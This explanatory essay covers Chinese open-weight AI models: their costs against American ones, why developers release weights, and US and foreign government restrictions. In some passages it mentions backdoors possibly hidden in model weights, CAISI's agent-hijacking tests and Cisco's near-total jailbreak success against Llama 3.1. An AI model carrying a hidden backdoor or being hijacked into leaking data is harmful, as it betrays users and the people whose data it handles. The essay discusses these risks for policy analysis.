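CAISI has compared costs twice, with opposite results. In September 2025 it found that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's V3.1 at 35% lower cost, on average, across 13 benchmarks. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability that didn't cost much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Both studies measured the cost of completing the tasks, which is more useful than the price per token because some models use many more tokens to reach the same answer.

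The price list still shows why the model that is cheaper for one job can be more expensive for another. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 complaints to summarise, each taking 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, for a total of 3 million input and 1 million output tokens.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
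| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Total with no input cached | $8.70 | $6.75 |
| Total with 90% of input cached | $4.04 | $4.93 |

Input is cached when the server has recently processed the same opening text and can reuse its calculations. If 2,700 of the 3,000 input tokens are instructions repeated before every complaint, the server can reuse 90% of the input and V4 Pro is cheaper. If most of the input is the complaint, GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper. The two models cost the same when about 62% of the input is cached.

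These are the developers' own prices, and the insurer would get DeepSeek's price only by sending its complaints to DeepSeek. Western hosts set their own prices for V4 Pro, and if a host gives no discount for cached input, much of the advantage in this example disappears. If the insurer self-hosts, it pays for the machines even when they are idle.

The savings are much larger for companies that would otherwise use a top American model for everything. Kimi K3 cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5 at launch, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that the best models are more than everyday work needs and that cheaper ones can cost up to 50 times less. But a company can also save by moving its routine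 work to a small American model, and on CAISI's figures the further savings from the Chinese model are modest and depend on the task.

### Why Chinese developers give the weights away

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 shows one reason. Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. It published the weights later that month, so other companies could run K3 on their own chips and Moonshot could reach customers it lacked the capacity to serve. According to Xinhua, Moonshot announced that developers everywhere could freely download, run and adapt the model for internal research or for products.

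Chip shortages affect the whole Chinese AI industry. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders estimate that China is about two years behind the United States in computing power. Open weights give Chinese chipmakers a shared set of models to design for.

Alibaba has a further motive because it sells cloud computing, and a programmer who learns to build with a free Qwen model may later rent its machines to run it. Outside developers also improve the models and write software for them, which attracts more users. Luong (2026) calls this a feedback loop in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, and counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. It isn't clear that the strategy will make money. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of these businesses uncertain, and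 the House committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state-backed investors and subsidised computing.

The Chinese government supports open release. According to the House committees, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees read this as a plan to make other countries dependent. The researchers' phrase does describe such a plan, but it doesn't show that Moonshot or Alibaba publishes weights on government orders, and both companies have ordinary commercial reasons to publish them.

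Those reasons may not last. A company that gives its product away to win customers will eventually want to charge them, and Beijing's enthusiasm for open source also has limits. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged his audience at a July 2026 conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" but warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech.

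### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen of the two House committees, both Republicans, compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it anyway because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen argue that AI models are spreading for the same reasons, and that removing them will be harder because people can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products.

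A Chinese model inside a product is much harder to find than a radio on a mast. Cursor's users learned that Composer 2 had a Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it.

The comparison with network equipment is weaker on control. Network equipment carries live traffic and relies on its maker for updates and repairs, whereas Alibaba can't alter, recall or switch off a copy of Qwen that a company has downloaded. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the model on American servers. Hidden behaviour in the weights would remain a danger, but it would not give the developer remote control over the copy.

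The developer does control the next version, which it can withhold, delay or publish under a different licence. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive in China. This may happen, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025 and the releases have continued. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights three months after Xi's speech.

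A company cut off from new versions would feel the effect gradually. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after a closed model reached the same score. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, and a year after its release it will be about 14 months behind. That lag would hardly matter to a company summarizing complaints, but one selling a programming tool would lose customers.

### Kimi K3's licence and the cost of switching

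The licence terms have already changed once. ChinaTechNews's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that R1 is free for commercial use, but that Moonshot published K3 under its own licence, which requires large-scale business users to have a commercial agreement. That requirement qualifies Moonshot's announcement that developers could use K3 freely, and it is consistent with the company's revenue-sharing deal with AWS.

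DoorDash can keep running its copy of Kimi K2.6 on the terms that came with it. If it wants K3, and the K3 licence counts it as a large user, it will have to negotiate with Moonshot, a Beijing company it has never had to pay. The strength of its bargaining position depends on how easily it can switch to another developer's model.

DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. DoorDash has an interest in playing down its dependence, but the range is plausible. To switch models, the insurer would first rerun the 1,000 complaints on the new one, which would cost less than $10 at the prices above. Most of the expense would come from checking the results, which would take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks, at five minutes a summary. If the insurer had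 fine-tuned the old model, it would have to train the new one as well, so it should keep its training examples and test questions. An agent connected to the claims system would take longer to replace, because staff would have to test every action it can perform.

On these estimates, leaving a Chinese model is much easier than replacing a rural phone network, if the company knows where it uses the model. Several of the report's 12 recommendations address that condition. The chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. The chairmen also want the government to test Chinese models systematically, and to bar them from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal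 use. Those bans would not affect Airbnb's ordinary customer support. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

### American open-weight models

In August 2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, to call for American alternatives to Chinese models. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he wrote that researchers and businesses need models they can study and alter, and that they will build on Chinese ones if America doesn't supply them. At the time, Chinese organisations had made the top ten open-weight models on LMArena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Lambert counted five strong Chinese laboratories and one leading American one, Meta.

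Lambert asked for at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. According to Slashdot, he estimated that the chips would cost $100 million or more. The ATOM Project called for several such laboratories in a later version of its website. Lambert also wants developers to publish training data and code, which would help outsiders investigate why a model behaves as it does.

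American models have since found many users. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had 20 times as many downloads as that tenth-place model after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after 60 days. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 never reached the tenth-place level, though GLM-5 easily did. Google's Gemma models are the base for about a tenth of new derivatives. OpenAI's model is also easier for the insurer to self-host than R1, because its roughly 120 billion weights need less than a fifth of the memory at the same precision.

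American open-weight models remained behind Chinese ones in quality for most of 2026. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) found in August that open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed Chinese ones in programming and agent work. In the ranking the House committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

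That ranking is already out of date. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that several Western companies released open models within a week in the autumn. On 1 December, eleven days after the committees' report, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model. Raschka scores Ergo at 323, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo is about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model and matches a score that Claude Fable 5 first reached in June.

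For summarising complaints, three months is a small sacrifice to avoid relying on a Chinese developer, if Ergo's running costs and licence are acceptable. An American developer can let its customers down too. Meta's Llama had 37% of the open-weight traffic OpenRouter recorded in January 2025, but it had dropped out of the monthly top ten by August, after a disappointing new version. Companies that had built on Llama kept their copies, but they had to look elsewhere for a better model, and many of the best were Chinese.

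## Which laws and government orders apply, and the case for wider bans

An insurer that has chosen a Chinese model for its price and quality still has to check whether using it is legal. So far, it usually is. Most governments that acted against DeepSeek restricted its app, or its products on government computers, but left private companies free to run the downloaded weights. The United States is stricter with companies that sell software to the government, and some members of Congress want to go much further.

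### Six foreign measures from 2025

| | What the authorities did | Legal basis | Weights run without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January | The data regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Not covered |
| Taiwan, January and February | The government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek | Rules on products that endanger information security | No separate treatment |
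| Australia, February | Home Affairs told departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Protective Security Policy Framework | Probably covered on government systems |
| South Korea, February | Ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, and the privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new app downloads | Privacy law, for the suspension | Not covered by the suspension |
| Germany, June | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act | Not covered |
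| Czech Republic, July | The cybersecurity agency issued a warning, and the government barred state bodies from using DeepSeek | Cybersecurity law | Exempt under the warning, on conditions |

Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data and found the reply "totally insufficient", according to TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*. The regulator's order binds the Chinese companies behind the app. An Italian firm that runs R1 on its own machines sends those companies no data, so the order doesn't apply to it.

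The Korean suspension lasted about two months. The regulator found that DeepSeek had passed prompts to a ByteDance company without users' consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and Koreans could download the app again from late April 2025. The limits on government computers were a separate measure, which The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) attributes to concerns about data collection and leaks. The Italian, Australian, Taiwanese and Czech measures had no expiry date. The German measure left Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the app, so it was not a ban.

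The Czech agency distinguished most clearly between the app and the weights. It exempted DeepSeek's open models if they run locally, their source code is open to inspection and they have no contact with DeepSeek's servers. That fits the evidence about data, though running a model locally does not remove every risk.

General data protection law matters more to the European insurer than any of these orders. A complaint that mentions an illness contains health data, which the GDPR generally lets the insurer send to China only with certain safeguards. In the Berlin commissioner's view, DeepSeek had failed to show that it had them. If the insurer rents DeepSeek-V3.1 from AWS in Stockholm, DeepSeek receives none of the data, so the problem doesn't arise.

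### American rules before the Homeland Security order

American agencies first restricted their own staff. On 31 January 2025 NASA barred employees from using DeepSeek with agency data or on agency devices and networks, and the House of Representatives told staff not to install it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Commerce Department bureaus had imposed their own bans by March, according to Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

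In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to ban the DeepSeek app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists exceptions for national security and research. The act also requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and restricts defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

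An American insurer with no government contracts can ignore all of this, but it must still follow the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). This rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that give Chinese companies access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, which for health data means data on more than 10,000 people within a year. If the insurer bought access to DeepSeek's own service and sent it medical details from 15,000 people's claims, it could break the rule. Alston & Bird's *DeekSeek Grabs Headlines But Could It Be Unlawful by April* warned companies about this before the rule took effect. Processing the same claims with the same model on AWS would not raise this problem.

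### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security issued a much broader order on 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it in the Federal Register, its official journal, until 20 October. The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that act, a council drawn from several agencies recommends excluding a risky supplier. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that Homeland Security then issues the order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

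The DHS order, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. The order doesn't cover national security systems, and The Korea Times notes that it doesn't ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

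Most of the risks Homeland Security gives are about DeepSeek's own service, which runs on servers in China, collects personal details when users open an account, and has an iPhone app with serious flaws. The department relies on NowSecure's analysis for the app's flaws, but NowSecure itself suggested that companies wanting the model run it elsewhere. Only one of the quoted risks applies to a copy in Virginia, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's results on agent hijacking support the part about vulnerabilities, but the evidence for malware is much thinner. Homeland Security therefore has a good case for removing the app and a weaker one for removing every product built on the weights, although a government may reasonably accept less risk than an insurer would.

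Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of politicising trade and technology. Mao said Beijing would protect the rights of Chinese companies, but announced no countermeasure in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes.

### A contractor that uses a DeepSeek derivative

Suppose a software company sells a federal agency a tool that summarises flood claims. The tool runs on AWS in Virginia and uses a copy of R1 that the company has trained further on old claims.

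If the tool sent claims to DeepSeek's own service, the agency would clearly have to remove it. The case is almost as clear for the company's derivative, because it was built from DeepSeek's weights and the quoted wording contains no condition about where a model runs or who has retrained it. The company should assume that the order covers its tool, even though the tool is hosted in Virginia.

Other cases are harder because Homeland Security didn't define "DeepSeek implementations". Suppose the company switches to an American model trained on R1's answers. None of the weights came from DeepSeek, but the developer used DeepSeek to make the model. Or suppose the tool runs on a purely American model, but the company's programmers wrote its software with a DeepSeek coding assistant. Read literally, "developed using" could cover that too. American laboratories have also adopted training methods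 that DeepSeek published. If using those methods counted, agencies might have to remove much American AI, which Homeland Security can hardly have intended.

An agency may not know what its software contains. Cursor's users didn't know that Composer 2 had a Chinese base, and Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) describes third-party products as a major problem for tracking. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) advised contractors to check their supply chains after an earlier order against the software company Acronis under the same act. For the flood-claims tool, this means tracing the model to its original base and asking the agency's contracting officer in writing about anything doubtful.

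Only agencies can apply for an exception, so the contractor has to persuade its customer to do so. The agency must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, then approves or refuses the request in writing.

The deadline is 60 days from the order's issue, but the notice doesn't explain how to count them. The deadline was 22 September if the count starts on 24 July, or 19 December if it starts at publication on 20 October. An agency that received the order in July may have had time to apply, but a contractor that first read it in October could be too late.

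Removal is supposed to be immediate, but DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The order encourages agencies to monitor traffic and log activity until they have finished, but it makes no exception for that period. The company can still sell the same tool to private insurers.

A court challenge looks difficult because the federal appeals court in Washington has already backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the court read the same act broadly.

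### A contract clause that covers other Chinese models

The Homeland Security order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so the company could comply by replacing R1 with Kimi K3. That switch might still conflict with a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government.

GSA softened this clause twice. Its March 2026 draft prohibited foreign AI outright, including open-source parts, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. In the June draft, GSA told contractors to "maximize" their use of models from American companies. That draft allowed incidental foreign parts but, according to Holland & Knight (2026), still ruled out core models from developers controlled by adversary governments.

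The final clause took effect on 19 October. It covers AI that the government buys, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The company's programmers could therefore use Kimi as an internal assistant, but the clause would cover the flood-claims tool.

GSA kept requirements on foreign control but relaxed them for some open models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors needn't pass these requirements on to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, shows that open-weight models are a separate category that doesn't get the same relief. This category generally includes the leading Chinese models. It also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss,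 though an American developer should find the foreign-control requirements much easier to meet.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest bill in January 2025, days after R1 came out. It would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property from China, exporting American AI there, and doing joint research. Downloading Qwen's weights could count as an import, so the bill could make Airbnb's customer support illegal, along with DoorDash's code reviewer.

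The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is far narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced it in February 2025, and a Senate bill has the same aim. According to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the Senate text covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write removal standards. A copy of R1 that AWS runs is hard to describe as an application from High-Flyer, so the Homeland Security order already goes further than this bill on products built by others.

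The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would apply to developers from China and other countries the law treats as adversaries. The council behind the Homeland Security order would publish a list of these developers' AI, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it except for purposes such as research and testing. Qwen, Kimi and GLM could all be listed.

Of these proposals, Congress has enacted only the limits on defence and intelligence systems. In the autumn of 2026, AWS was openly selling Kimi K3, which Hawley's bill would have made very risky. The two House chairmen were still asking for a federal ban on Chinese models in November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

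The president might not need a new law to restrict Chinese models. Alston & Bird noted in early 2025 that a 2019 executive order on foreign technology could support limits on licensing, downloading or using DeepSeek. The emergency behind that order now runs until May 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *ICTS National Emergency Extended One Year* (2026). The Commerce Department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software to Americans. Restricting model weights would be harder because the underlying emergency law exempts trade in "informational materials". That exemption helped TikTok's users block a ban in 2020, and someone would surely argue that it also covers weights, which are freely published files of numbers.

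### OpenAI's proposal and the distillation advisory

OpenAI's proposal on Chinese AI, though unclear on an important point, was narrower than the ban on DeepSeek described in news reports in March 2025. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It suggested giving friendly countries easier access to American AI chips if they banned Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks.

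OpenAI didn't explain whether "models" meant DeepSeek's own service or also copies of the weights on Western servers. A spokesperson later said the company wasn't asking to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek, only to open up chip exports to countries whose data centres avoid risky Chinese technology. OpenAI would gain under either reading, because it sells models that compete with DeepSeek's.

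Other American companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, criticised GSA's June draft because it might exclude open models, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This principle suits Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft, which rents out Chinese models on Azure. Andrews's principle works well for privacy but less well for censorship or a possible backdoor, because those come with the weights.

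The distillation dispute gave supporters of a ban a different argument. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from leading American models over millions of exchanges, starting no later than late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

Those quantities are small compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's initial training, but large enough to matter, since DeepSeek made its own small versions of R1 with about 800,000 examples. But the total doesn't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from American ones.

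Distillation also doesn't make the resulting weights dangerous to a customer. A developer that copied Claude's answers may have broken Anthropic's terms, but the insurer that later downloads the model doesn't agree to those terms by doing so. The argument for a ban based on distillation is about fairness and deterrence, and Homeland Security didn't cite the advisory in its order. If the accusation is true, American laboratories have a real grievance. They also have a commercial interest in excluding cheaper rivals.

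### Would a general ban be justified?

The best argument for a ban on private use is that testing can't rule out a backdoor, and the Chinese state may want one. The longer a ban is delayed, the harder the models will be to remove. A ban would also burden companies less now that Amazon has published Ergo, an American substitute that is nearly as good.

A ban would mainly restrain law-abiding companies. Criminals could still download GLM-5.3 from a server abroad, so a ban would do little to stop hacking. The government could easily stop AWS and Microsoft from renting out Chinese models, but it would struggle to find copies on companies' own machines. Some smaller users might quietly switch from a cloud with filters to a private copy without them, which would make hijacking more likely.

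Country of origin is also a crude measure of a model's security. A ban on Chinese models would block GLM-5.2, which withstood CAISI's public hijacking attacks, but still allow Meta's Llama 3.1, which Cisco jailbroke in almost every attempt.

If the aim is to punish distillation, the form of the ban matters too. R1 is free, so a ban on private copies would do little harm to DeepSeek and more to its American users. A ban on revenue-sharing deals like the one for Kimi K3 would directly reduce a Chinese developer's income, but also AWS's.

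Companies that want to choose models freely can reasonably reply that they bear most, though not all, of the consequences when a model summarises their customers' complaints badly. A travel company's customers can't inspect the model that handles their bookings, and a hijacked agent may leak the data of people who never chose it. Airbnb and DoorDash also save money with these models, so they have an incentive to judge the risk small.

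Common testing standards would deal with these problems better than a rule about nationality. A government could require every model to pass the same hijacking tests before a company connects it to customers' accounts, and could publish the results. The testers would also have to treat filters the same way for every model. Standards would benefit some businesses too, because security companies would sell the tests and large clouds could afford them more easily than small hosts. Testing would not settle whether a model has a backdoor, so a ban is easier to defend for power stations than for customer support.
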